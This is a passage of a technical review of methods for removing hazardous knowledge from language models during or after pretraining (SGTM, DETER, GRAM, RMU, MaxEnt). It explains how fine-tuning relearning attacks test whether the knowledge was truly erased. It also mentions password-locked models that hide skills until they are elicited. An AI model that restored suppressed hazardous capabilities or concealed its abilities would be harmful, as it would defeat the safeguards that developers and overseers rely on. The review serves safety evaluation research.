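The SGTM model ended training with a higher loss on general text than either filtered model, and a worse model might learn any subject more slowly, not just biology. To test this, the researchers went back to earlier checkpoints (saved copies) of the filtered models that had about the same loss on general text as the finished SGTM model. These came from step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict filter.

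Under the same attack on these checkpoints, the SGTM model took about as many steps to relearn biology as the weak-filter model, and its biology loss stayed above the strict-filter model's for roughly the first 100 steps. So general damage probably explains SGTM's small lead over the weak filter in the first comparison. It doesn't explain the much larger gap between SGTM and RMU, because the weak-filter model also relearns far more slowly than the RMU model.

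The match isn't exact, because training lowers the learning rate gradually towards the end and the checkpoints came from before it had finished doing so. Two models can have the same general loss and still respond differently to fine-tuning. Filtered models trained from the start on a shorter schedule would be a cleaner comparison.

A second worry is that the loss can fall without the model relearning any biology. Suppose that deleting the designated parameters lowers the output score of the word "enzyme" everywhere, so that its probability is one in a million even where it belongs. Each occurrence of the word then adds 13.8 to the loss. Adding a constant to the word's score that raises its probability to one in a thousand reduces this to 6.9, although the model has learned nothing about when to expect the word.

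Shilov and colleagues removed this effect by *logit calibration*. The logits are the output scores before they become probabilities, one for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The researchers added a trainable constant to each score and chose the constants to minimise

$$L_{\text{forget}} + 100\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

The factor of 100 prevents the calibration from improving performance on biology by worsening performance on everything else. The filtered models received the same calibration, using both forget and retain data.

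A constant can correct the model's estimate of how common a word is overall, but it can't teach the model where the word belongs. If the loss is still high after calibration, the deletion did more than push down the scores of biology words across the board. But the model might still hold the knowledge in a form that needs a more complicated repair. For example, an RMU model's scrambled activations differ from one text to another, so a fixed list of constants couldn't unscramble them.

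Calibration also does not show how the loss is spread over the tokens. Suppose 95 tokens out of 100 have a loss of 3 and the other 5 have a loss of 13. The average is 3.5, the same as if every token had a loss of 3.5. But with the uneven losses, the model may predict most biology as well as it did before the deletion and fail on only a few words.

The researchers therefore plotted the calibrated loss of every token in the biology test set. Compared with the filtered models, SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses and no large group with extreme losses, so its higher average came from worse predictions across much of the subject. This rules out damage to only a few words, but a method that left the knowledge intact and broke one step needed to use it would also raise the loss on most tokens.

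### A fast part and a slow part

Right after ablation, the SGTM model had a higher biology loss than the weak-filter model. Its loss fell faster at first during fine-tuning, and then the two loss curves merged. Shilov and colleagues think the faster initial drop means that SGTM removed some biology knowledge only superficially. They also think it removed a substantial part more deeply, because the loss stayed high well into fine-tuning.

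A simple model shows how one curve can contain both. Let $t$ be the number of fine-tuning steps, and suppose the biology loss follows

$$L(t) = 2.90 + S\,e^{-t/20} + D\,e^{-t/150}$$

$S$ is the part of the extra loss that fine-tuning repairs quickly, such as loss from knowledge that one broken connection has cut off. $D$ is the part that takes longer to repair, because the model has to learn the material again. All numbers here are invented. The target loss is 3.00.

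| | Slow part only ($S=0$, $D=1.0$) | Fast and slow parts ($S=0.4$, $D=1.0$) | Larger slow part ($S=0$, $D=1.4$) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss before fine-tuning | 3.90 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Loss after 20 steps | 3.78 | 3.92 | 4.13 |
| Loss after 60 steps | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.84 |
| Steps to the target | 345 | 345 | 396 |

The second and third models have the same loss right after deletion, so a test of performance after ablation can't distinguish them, even though the third has lost more knowledge that it must relearn. The first and second models reach the target at the same step because the fast part has vanished long before then. A researcher who reported only the step count would miss the fast part and call these two models equally robust.

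An earlier threshold would show the difference. The first model takes about 90 steps to close half of the gap between its starting loss and the target, and the second takes about 50. The researchers could report the steps needed to close a quarter, half and all of the gap without extra measurements, since they already have the whole curve.

The SGTM model looks more like the second column than the third. Its biology loss started above the weak-filter model's, but the curves merged, and in the matched comparison both models reached the target at about the same time. SGTM's main advantage was that it produced a higher biology loss than the weak filter at any given level of general ability. If the extra loss disappears early in an attack, much of that advantage protects mainly against people who can prompt the model but not fine-tune it.

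The early drop has other possible explanations. Learning curves tend to be steepest at the start, so a model that simply knew less biology might also improve faster at first. It should then reach the target later, as in the third column. SGTM did take 25 steps longer than the weak filter in the unmatched comparison, but that difference is too small to settle the question. The deletion might also have disturbed the later layers in a way that mostly affects biology text. Fine-tuning would repair that quickly, so only some of the improvement would come from stored knowledge.

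Fine-tuning the ablated model on general text that contains no biology would help separate these explanations. If biology loss still dropped quickly, the remaining parameters must have held information useful for biology that fine-tuning made usable again. A relearning attack that trains on half the biology topics and tests on the other half would serve a similar purpose.

The fast part is clearer in RMU, where researchers have removed it directly. An informal research note from 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, compares the activations of a seven-billion-parameter model before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the unlearned model adds a large vector in almost the same direction every time, which obscures the rest of the signal. Without any fine-tuning, the researchers estimated that direction from the average difference between the two models' activations and prevented the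 unlearned model from writing to it.

The model went back to writing coherent answers, though not always the original ones. The change recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost to RMU on questions about hazardous biology and about 45% on cybersecurity. The remaining loss may be the deeper part of RMU's effect. The researchers suggest that RMU takes over neurons that used to help with these subjects and makes them write the disruptive vector, but their attempts to check this were inconclusive. No one has isolated a single direction like this in an SGTM model, and the fast part of that model's relearning may have a different cause.

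### How much biology was there to remove

SGTM's good result also depends on how much biology the model knew before anyone deleted anything. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues converted losses into computing power. They trained four ordinary models, with 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve of the form

$$L = k\,C^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training and $k$ and $\beta$ are constants, fitted separately for each kind of test text. For any other model, the curve gives the computation with which ordinary training would reach the same loss. The *compute penalty* is the share of the full training budget that this saves. A penalty of 95% means that ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 5% of the budget, and a negative penalty means that it would have needed more than the full budget.

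| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM, after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

A high penalty is desirable for biology but undesirable for the other rows. SGTM lost less medicine and chemistry knowledge than the strict filter but much more than the weak one. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general subjects because they used the same training budget on fewer topics.

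The 99% figure is less certain than the other biology figures. The smallest model used to fit the curve had about 1.8% of the largest model's training budget, so a result equivalent to 1% is just below the measured range.

Before its designated parameters were deleted, the SGTM model already predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the budget, an 85% penalty. Deleting the parameters lowered that 15% to about 1%. Most of the shortfall therefore existed before the deletion, because the model had never learned biology well.

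The masks probably explain this. Data labelled as biology could update only 4.2 million parameters, while in the ordinary model it could update all 254 million. A small module that learned little biology also has little to leak into the rest of the network. So the slow relearning partly shows that SGTM stopped the model from learning biology, which filtering also does. It is weaker evidence that a network can learn a subject well and keep all of it in one removable set of parameters.

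A developer who wants to offer the full model to vetted users needs that stronger result. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version that had 256 designated hidden units per block and let labelled biology data also update the embedding table and the feedforward layers' output weights. The penalty on biology before ablation fell to 30%, with almost no penalty on other subjects. After ablation, the biology penalty was 88%.

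| Version | Biology before ablation, as a share of the ordinary budget | After ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default SGTM | 15% | 1% |
| Looser SGTM | 70% | 12% |

The weak-filter model is at 5% on the same scale. The looser version is much more useful before ablation, but after ablation it has more biology knowledge than a model trained with the weak filter. Some of that knowledge comes from the design, since labelled biology data trained parameters that the developer doesn't delete.

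The relearning results come from the default version. The looser version would be a harder test, because it has far more biology that could remain hidden and more ways for that biology to reach the remaining parameters. Its ablated model would probably reach the target sooner than the weak-filter model, since it starts with more biology knowledge. Comparing this ablated model with an ordinary model that has the same biology loss would show whether it also retains knowledge that the loss doesn't reflect.

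## When slow relearning does not show that knowledge is absent

The SGTM model relearned biology about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. That is evidence of removal only if missing knowledge is the main cause of slow relearning. *DETER*, by Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, shows that slow relearning can have a different main cause. Their largest model needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model that had been trained with almost no medical text.

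### Suppressing medicine during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked 20% of the corpus. The removed portion included 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of it was not medical.

A filtered model trains on what is left. DETER does the same, but after every 50 ordinary training steps it takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents, which make up 5% of the original corpus. In simplified form, that step is

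$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is the current step size and $c$ makes the suppression step larger than an ordinary one. The researchers set $c$ to 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. The 50 ordinary steps in between give the model a chance to repair damage to other subjects. The whole procedure adds about 2% to the cost of training.

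They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until its loss on other PubMed papers fell to that of an unfiltered model. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took. "Token filtering" is Rathi and Radford's method of hiding individual medical tokens. RMU started from the filtered model.

| Parameters | Filtered | Token filtering | Filtered, then RMU | DETER | DETER ÷ filtered |
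| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

DETER did fairly little damage to other knowledge. Compared with filtering alone, it raised the loss on general text by 0.03 to 0.06. The increase was larger for biology, the retained subject closest to medicine. Loss on biology questions rose by 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.15 for the largest, though the suppression was also gentler in the largest model.

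The ratio of 20 is only approximate. Each fine-tuning step used about 41,000 tokens, so the largest filtered model reached the target in two or three steps and the DETER model in about 51, or 2.09 million tokens. A difference of one step for the filtered model would move the ratio between about 17 and 25. The trend with size is more reliable because DETER's token count rose more than fivefold, though the researchers pretrained each model only once. The 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, so an attacker could easily fine-tune on that many.

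### What the extra fine-tuning repairs

A filtered model already contains so little medical knowledge that missing knowledge alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference, but it could. The filter missed about 1% of the medical documents, which by a rough calculation left the largest model with some 20 million tokens of medical text, about ten times what the attack used. DETER may have erased what the filtered model learned from those documents. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether their models differ in leftover medical knowledge or in how they organise what they know.

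Suppression could even add information to the weights that filtering would keep out. A gradient-ascent step makes the correct next word less likely, so the update depends on what that word is. Deeb and Roger define removal to mean that the weights would be the same if the facts were different. A perfectly filtered model meets this definition, but a model trained to avoid the right answers may not.

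A high starting loss may add little to the fine-tuning a model needs to relearn. Before the attack, the largest DETER model's PubMed loss was 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, while the filtered model's was only 0.21 above. In a side experiment with the smallest model, the researchers changed how the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) stored its running averages. The PubMed loss was 0.47 above the unfiltered model's when pretraining and suppression had separate averages, and 10.99 above when they shared them. Both versions needed about the same amount of fine-tuning, roughly 1.6 times as much as the filtered model, because nearly all of the additional loss disappeared in the first few steps.

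To examine what the models relearned, the researchers also measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical exam and reference questions, before the attack and again when the model first reached the PubMed target. These are the results for the models with 521 million parameters, relative to the unfiltered model.

| Model | Medical question loss before | At the PubMed target | PubMed tokens used |
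| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered | +1.37 | +1.54 | 0.12 million |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 | 0.18 million |
| Filtered, then RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 | 0.16 million |
| DETER | +5.33 | +2.32 | 1.58 million |

The filtered model reached the target without improving on medical questions. Three steps on PubMed probably taught it the vocabulary and style of research papers. The unfiltered model had seen less of these on educational web pages. So the attack measures how soon a model can predict medical papers, which can happen long before it relearns medicine. RMU and DETER had almost the same question loss before the attack, yet DETER needed ten times as much text as RMU to reach the target.

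### Faster, equal or slower than the reference

Relearning speed depends on how much knowledge a model has left and on how readily it learns. As a crude model, let $k$ be the share of the target knowledge still in the weights and $r$ the model's learning speed relative to a filtered reference. If the reference takes $N_{\text{ref}}$ steps, then

$$N = N_{\text{ref}}\,\frac{1-k}{r}$$

Suppose the reference takes 100 steps. A model that has kept half of the knowledge but learns half as fast also takes 100. A model that has kept none of the knowledge and learns half as fast takes 200, and so does a model that has kept 80% but learns a tenth as fast. The step count is therefore the same for these last two models, although one has lost all of the knowledge and the other only 20%.

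Relearning faster than the reference model is good evidence of leftover knowledge. The main alternative explanation is that the model learns everything faster, perhaps because it is better at language in general. Researchers can check this by fine-tuning both models on an unrelated subject.

Relearning at the same speed as the baseline shows that the model has no net advantage. This is evidence that the knowledge was removed if there is no reason to think the method made the model harder to train. Otherwise, leftover knowledge and slower learning might be cancelling each other out.

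A model that relearns a subject more slowly than the reference is harder to train on that subject, at least under that attack. This is useful to a developer who wants to slow attackers down, but it doesn't show that the model has less knowledge than one that never had any. A good control would be to teach the DETER model and the filtered model invented medical facts, which neither could have learned before. If the DETER model learned those slowly too, the cause would be a reduced ability to learn medicine. If it learned them at the normal speed, leftover knowledge in the filtered model would become a more plausible explanation.

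In *UNO*, an image-generation study, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) found both faster and slower relearning with the same methods. They made one small image generator forget the handwritten digit 1 and another forget male faces. After retraining each on 20 images of the forgotten class for 50 steps, they measured the change in how often it produced such images. They divided this change by the change in a generator trained without that class, so a score of 1 means that both changed equally.

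| Unlearning method | Digit 1 | Male faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S (a faster variant) | 0.29 | 1.53 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| An earlier feature-unlearning method | 0.26 | 1.44 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | not tested |

Mandal and Gottwald interpret the digit results as a sign of successful unlearning. The face scores suggest that the generators still held some information about male faces. The digit scores are harder to interpret, because the unlearned generators recovered less than a third as much as a comparison generator that had never seen a 1. Gradient ascent has the best score in the table, but it left the generator unable to draw any recognisable digits. The other methods barely changed image quality, so general damage doesn't explain their scores. Each score comes from a single attack and 128 generated images, so the small differences between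 methods mean little.

### Subtracting what a retrained model recovers

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) made the comparison with a retrained model part of the score. The paper studied image classifiers that had unlearned one class, using an attack that needs no images. The attack generates random points in the space of the classifier's last hidden layer, picks those the classifier classifies with the least confidence, and labels them as the forgotten class. It then retrains only the last layer. If the classifier recognises real images of the forgotten class afterwards, the earlier layers must still produce features that separate that class from the others.

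The *relearning score* combines two numbers between 0 and 1. $R_f$ is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and $R_r$ is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the retained classes. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$RS = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}, \qquad \Delta RS = RS_{\text{unlearned}} - RS_{\text{retrained}}$$

A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a classifier can't score well by assigning every picture to the forgotten class. $\Delta RS$ is how much the score exceeds that of a classifier trained without that class.

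Subtracting the retrained classifier's score makes a large difference. On CIFAR-10, that score was as high as 0.69, depending on the class. A score of 0.70 is therefore ordinary for a classifier that never saw the class, although it would look alarming without the subtraction. The unlearning method Bad Teacher scored up to 0.98, with an excess of up to 0.77, which is strong evidence that it had left the class's features in place.

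Small positive excesses need more careful interpretation, because Dehghani and colleagues report the highest value over ten classes. For plain fine-tuning on the retained classes, the highest excess was 0.18, yet fine-tuning recovered an average accuracy of 32.0% on the forgotten class, slightly below the retrained classifier's 32.7%. If two methods are equally good and the scores are noisy, the largest of ten differences will usually be positive. The average excess over the classes, with several retrained models for each class, would be better evidence.

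A negative excess is ambiguous in the same way as slow relearning. It may mean that unlearning scattered the features that would help to recognise the class, including features that a retrained classifier learns from other classes. The researchers warn that a failure to relearn doesn't show that the knowledge was completely erased.

### How long filtered models hold out

Filtered models' resistance to relearning varies greatly between studies. The largest filtered model in *DETER* reached its target after 0.1 million tokens, while the weak-filter model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment needed 85 million. The 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, were still resistant after 305 million tokens of biology papers.

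Much of the difference probably comes from what each study measured. *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to questions about hazardous biology, while the other two experiments measured the loss on ordinary text. The medical question scores above fit this explanation, since the filtered model caught up on PubMed text almost at once but made no progress on the questions. There is no standard number of steps that a model without the knowledge should need to learn it, so the reference model has to be tested with the same attack and the same measurement as the model under test.

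Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, so the researchers removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting their scores to fall, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. The same effect could explain some apparent relearning in other experiments.

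A weaker attack in the same study gives cleaner evidence. The researchers fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no special connection to hazardous biology. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, but had no effect on the filtered models. WikiText is unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken model the answers, so the model must have had them already.

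### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

Fine-tuning can *elicit* a skill the model already has or *teach* it a skill from scratch. The two should need very different amounts of information, so researchers can measure that amount as well as speed.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models that show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on 4 good demonstrations brought out the skill without the password, and using 512 was not much better. Demonstrations from a weaker model also worked in part. The locked models ended up better than that weaker model, so at least some of the skill must have come from their own weights.

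Limiting the number of trainable parameters is another way to limit how much information a relearning attack can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and that recovering 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands. A hundred parameters can't store a textbook of virology, so if a model's virology knowledge came back after training that few, the model must have had most of it already. The experiments measured skills that pretrained models had but did not readily show. A deliberately suppressed skill might take more parameters to recover.

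Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. As the model trains on $n$ examples, one records its loss on each example just before it learns from that example. One then subtracts what the finished model would lose on $n$ new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

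Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\theta_{i-1}$ are the parameters before the update on example $i$, and $\theta^*$ are the final parameters. The difference estimates how much useful information training added to the weights.

Suppose two hypothetical models start with a loss of 2.0 and end at 0.5 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.5 after the first 10 examples, so its total excess loss above 0.5 is 10 × 1.5 = 15 nats, or about 22 bits. The other improves steadily, so its excess loss averages 0.75 nats per example and totals 750 nats, or about 1,080 bits. The models perform equally well before and after fine-tuning, but the first probably had the skill already. *Bits That Count* (2026) found this pattern in several families of models, where eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level.

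For a suppressed model, a small excess is much more informative than a large one. A model can't learn a subject from a few bits, so quick success with that little information points to hidden knowledge. A large excess could mean the model learned the subject or spent many examples undoing the suppression. The largest DETER model started so far above its final loss that the excess would be large in either case. The measure also depends on the training procedure, as Donoway and colleagues stress, so a badly chosen learning rate can make elicitation look like teaching.

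### How the attacker's settings change the ranking

Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that reached the target fastest for each model. In the 113-million-parameter models trained with the common optimizer AdamW, the best rate was 0.0005 for the filtered model and 0.001 for DETER. The next rate up or down always took longer or never reached the target. Using the filtered model's best rate on both would have exaggerated DETER's advantage. An attacker was also slower when using AdamW on their main models, which were pretrained with a newer optimizer called Muon.

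*Deep Ignorance* used a learning rate of 0.00002 in all four runs. Two runs updated all the parameters, and two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The published curves show the average of the four runs rather than the strongest run, so they may understate the danger.

LoRA could also change the comparison between models. Its small matrices can store only a limited amount of information, and *Bits That Count* uses that limit to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. A LoRA attack may have enough capacity to restore a hidden skill but not to teach a missing one. It would then widen the gap between a model with leftover knowledge and a filtered one, while full fine-tuning might let the filtered model catch up.

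The effect of the data mix is less predictable. Adding WikiText to the biology papers didn't strengthen the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, although WikiText alone undid circuit breaking. In other experiments, combining forget and retain data recovered the most.

The choice of attack can reverse which model appears to retain less knowledge. Dehghani and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier one that uses five real pictures of the forgotten class. The table gives the average accuracy on that class after each attack for TinyImageNet, which has pictures in 200 classes. Before the attacks, all three classifiers had an accuracy at or near zero on the forgotten class.

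| Classifier | Five real pictures | Synthetic points only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained without the class | 4.2% | 39.4% |
| Unlearned with SalUn | 57.8% | 22.8% |
| Unlearned with Bad Teacher | 86.2% | 44.2% |

When the relearning attack uses only synthetic points, SalUn appears to have removed more than retraining did. With five real pictures, the attack recovers more than half of the class from the SalUn model but barely improves the retrained classifier. A researcher who ran only the synthetic attack would have missed that SalUn leaves the class easy to recover.

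## Removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code

Shilov and colleagues confined one subject to one set of parameters. A developer who wants to give virologists, security researchers and nuclear engineers different versions of a model needs several removable sets in the same network. In July 2026 Roland and colleagues published a method for this, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). They compared it with filtered models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

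### One module per subject

GRAM adds a small group of hidden units to every feedforward layer for each subject. In the model with 800 million parameters, each of the 24 layers has 6,400 ordinary hidden units and another 640 for each of four subjects, so each subject gets a module of about 49 million parameters. The rest of the model is the *core*, which remains after a developer deletes all the modules.

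When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Every such batch updates the module, but it updates the core only with a probability that the researchers call auxiliary spread. Batches of general text always update the core. A randomly chosen module also takes part in these batches with a second probability, so that the core learns to work with and without modules.

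SGTM never lets labelled forget data update the core. By contrast, Roland and colleagues set auxiliary spread to 0.5 in their main experiment, so about half of the virology batches also updated the core. This leakage is deliberate, so the test has to measure how much virology the core keeps.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report almost everything as a *compute ratio*. They record the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, about 100 times during its training. Then they fit a curve to these losses for each subject:

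$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Inverting the curve turns any loss $\ell$ into the number of steps at which the ordinary model reached it. Dividing by the steps that correspond to the ordinary model's own final loss gives the ratio:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}, \qquad L^{-1}(\ell) = (A/\ell)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

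With invented constants $A = 12$, $\alpha = 0.15$ and $s_0 = 0$, an ordinary model trained for 20,000 steps has a final loss of 2.72. An ablated model with a loss of 3.00 matches the ordinary model at about 10,300 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.52. If its loss were 2.90, the ratio would be 0.65, so a small change in loss can change the ratio substantially.

The measure is close to one minus the compute penalty that Shilov and colleagues used, but they compared several finished models, while this measure uses a single training run. In that run, the ordinary model's learning rate stays high until the last tenth, when it drops and the loss usually falls quickly. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means matching the ordinary model halfway through training, before this drop. A model trained to completion on less than half the compute might do just as well, so the ratio is safer for comparing methods than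 for estimating how much knowledge a model has.

### Competence against leakage

The researchers varied auxiliary spread in a small model with 26 million parameters, trained on 2 million children's stories sorted by topic. Four topics had modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The table gives compute ratios. The attack in the last column is 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 sequences from each removed topic.

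| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Letting the core learn from topic stories improves the whole model, including on the topics it is supposed to lose. With a spread of 1, the attack restores performance on the removed topics almost to the ordinary model's level.

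A spread of 0.3 gives nearly the same scores as filtering, and Roland and colleagues used it for their main comparison on stories. With a spread of 0, the ablated model is worse than a filtered one at everything, including general stories. Raising the spread to 0.3 improves the core but also leaks some of the topics into it. The scores may therefore match partly because the leakage makes up for a weaker core, so they don't necessarily show that the topics are as absent from the ablated model as from the filtered one.

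The individual topics offer better evidence. With all four modules deleted, GRAM scored 0.61 on deadlines, 0.69 on aliens, 0.90 on bygone eras and 0.85 on cultural traditions. A model trained without any of these topics scored 0.64, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.84. General damage would be unlikely to reproduce that pattern. The high scores for eras and traditions also show that there was little to remove on those topics, since a model that never read those stories predicts them almost as well as one that did.

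The stories the models write show a similar effect. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring noise. The ordinary model continues with a spaceship landing in the yard. GRAM writes about a small glowing alien when the aliens module is in place, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it is removed. The filtered model also writes about a robot.

When the second probability was set so that a module took part in every batch of general stories, the core came to depend on having one, and deleting all the modules cut its score on general stories to 0.79. At that setting, a drop in score on the removed topics would be weak evidence of where the model had stored them. Moderate values kept the score on general stories at about 0.93 with or without a module.

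### An attack with a fixed budget

The *elicited forget* score is the compute ratio on a removed subject after a relearning attack. For the larger models the attack goes as follows:

1. Take 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the removed subject's training data, about half a million tokens in all.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the ablated model on them for up to 200 passes, at a quarter of the peak learning rate used in pretraining.
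3. Stop when the loss on held-out text no longer improves, keep the lowest loss reached and convert it into a compute ratio.

The attacks on SGTM and in *DETER* instead measure how much text a model needs to reach a fixed target loss. Scoring the largest *DETER* models after half a million tokens would probably show that the suppressed model had relearned less than the filtered one, but not that it needed twenty times as much text to reach the target loss.

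A fixed budget subjects every model to the same attack and puts the scores before and after it on the same scale, so a large jump is easy to see. One weakness is that the result holds for only one amount of text. Two models that tie after half a million tokens, perhaps fifty research papers, may differ a lot after five hundred papers. Trying only one learning rate is another weakness.

### Four methods at 800 million parameters

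The main experiment used about 16 billion tokens of general data: educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Each of the four removable subjects had 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The data for these subjects were papers on virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity, and code in Lisp, a fairly unusual programming language that stood in for specialised programming.

The researchers put 160 million tokens of papers on other subjects into the general data, in the same format. This was a sensible precaution because the core, unlike the filtered model in *DETER*, learned the style of research papers before the attack. A change in the loss is therefore more likely to come from the subject itself.

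The study compared GRAM with three alternatives. *Filtering* trained five separate models, one on general data alone and four on general data plus one subject each. *Filter + LoRA* trained a core on general data only, froze it, and trained a low-rank adapter on top for each subject. *MaxEnt* applied unlearning to the ordinary model after training.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, proposed the objective behind MaxEnt. It raises the entropy of the model's predictions on forget data while a second term protects the rest:

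$$\min_\theta \; -H_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta), \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

$H$ is averaged over the positions in the text, and $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. $H$ is largest when every token is equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 whatever the right answer is. A model that lacks the knowledge doesn't make such uniform predictions. When Yuan and colleagues questioned a model that had never seen a set of invented facts, it gave plausible but made-up answers to 74% of the questions. They chose maximum entropy partly to avoid such answers, so their method isn't meant to reproduce what a filtered model would do.

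The table gives compute ratios averaged over five configurations. One removes all four subjects, and each of the others keeps one subject and removes three.

| Method | General data | Kept subject | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filter + LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
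| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt has the best score on the removed subjects before the attack and by far the worst after it. The filtered models learned very little from half a million tokens, so nearly all of MaxEnt's recovery must have come from knowledge its weights still held. A later study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined public models that had unlearned cybersecurity and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

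GRAM comes much closer to filtering but doesn't quite match it. The attack raised GRAM's score by 0.09, compared with 0.05 for filtering, and the 90% confidence intervals for the two final scores (0.63 ± 0.02 and 0.58 ± 0.01) don't overlap. Some leftover knowledge is to be expected, because the core had trained on half of the labelled batches. Roland and colleagues describe GRAM as strongly robust to this attack, which seems fair compared with MaxEnt, though a small amount of leakage is visible.

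The averages also combine very different subjects. With the virology module kept and the other three deleted, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The averages imply roughly 0.7 for virology when its module is deleted, if a subject's score doesn't depend on which other modules are present. Deleting the Lisp module removes nearly everything the model learned from the Lisp data. Deleting the cybersecurity module has much less effect, probably because the general data already covers a lot of computing. The cybersecurity module may well hold everything it was meant to, even though the remaining model would still know a good deal about the subject.

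### Why adapters make a good control

A layer with a low-rank adapter uses $W + BA$, where $W$ is the frozen weight matrix and training updates only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. Whatever the model learns from the virology papers is therefore in the adapter, and deleting the adapter restores exactly the model that existed before it was trained on them.

The design guarantees that this worked, so the adapters are useful for testing the measurements. They have the same number of parameters as GRAM's modules, and the whole procedure uses the same computation, so their score is roughly what GRAM would get with no leakage from labelled data. After the attack, the adapter model scored 0.56 and GRAM scored 0.63. The adapter model also scored slightly below the filtered models, but its core had trained for somewhat less time, and four of the five filtered models had read about one of the other special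 subjects. The lower score can't mean that the adapter model removed more knowledge, because the filtered models never learned the removed subject.

The guarantee covers only the updates, not the frozen core. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), which similarly confines new training to private modules, does not claim to remove knowledge, because the frozen shared parameters may already support similar behaviour. An adapter on an ordinary pretrained model would have this problem. Here the core is a filtered model, so the effectiveness of the control depends on how well the filter worked.

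Module shape doesn't seem to matter. In models with 100 million parameters, the researchers swapped the two designs, building GRAM's modules as adapters and the adapter method's modules as extra hidden units, and the scores still depended on the training method. GRAM's practical advantage is that its modules combine better. With all four switched on, GRAM's virology score fell from 0.99 to 0.95 and its general performance fell to 0.90. With adapters, virology fell from 0.95 to 0.78 and general performance fell to 0.76. Neither method involved training with several modules on at once.

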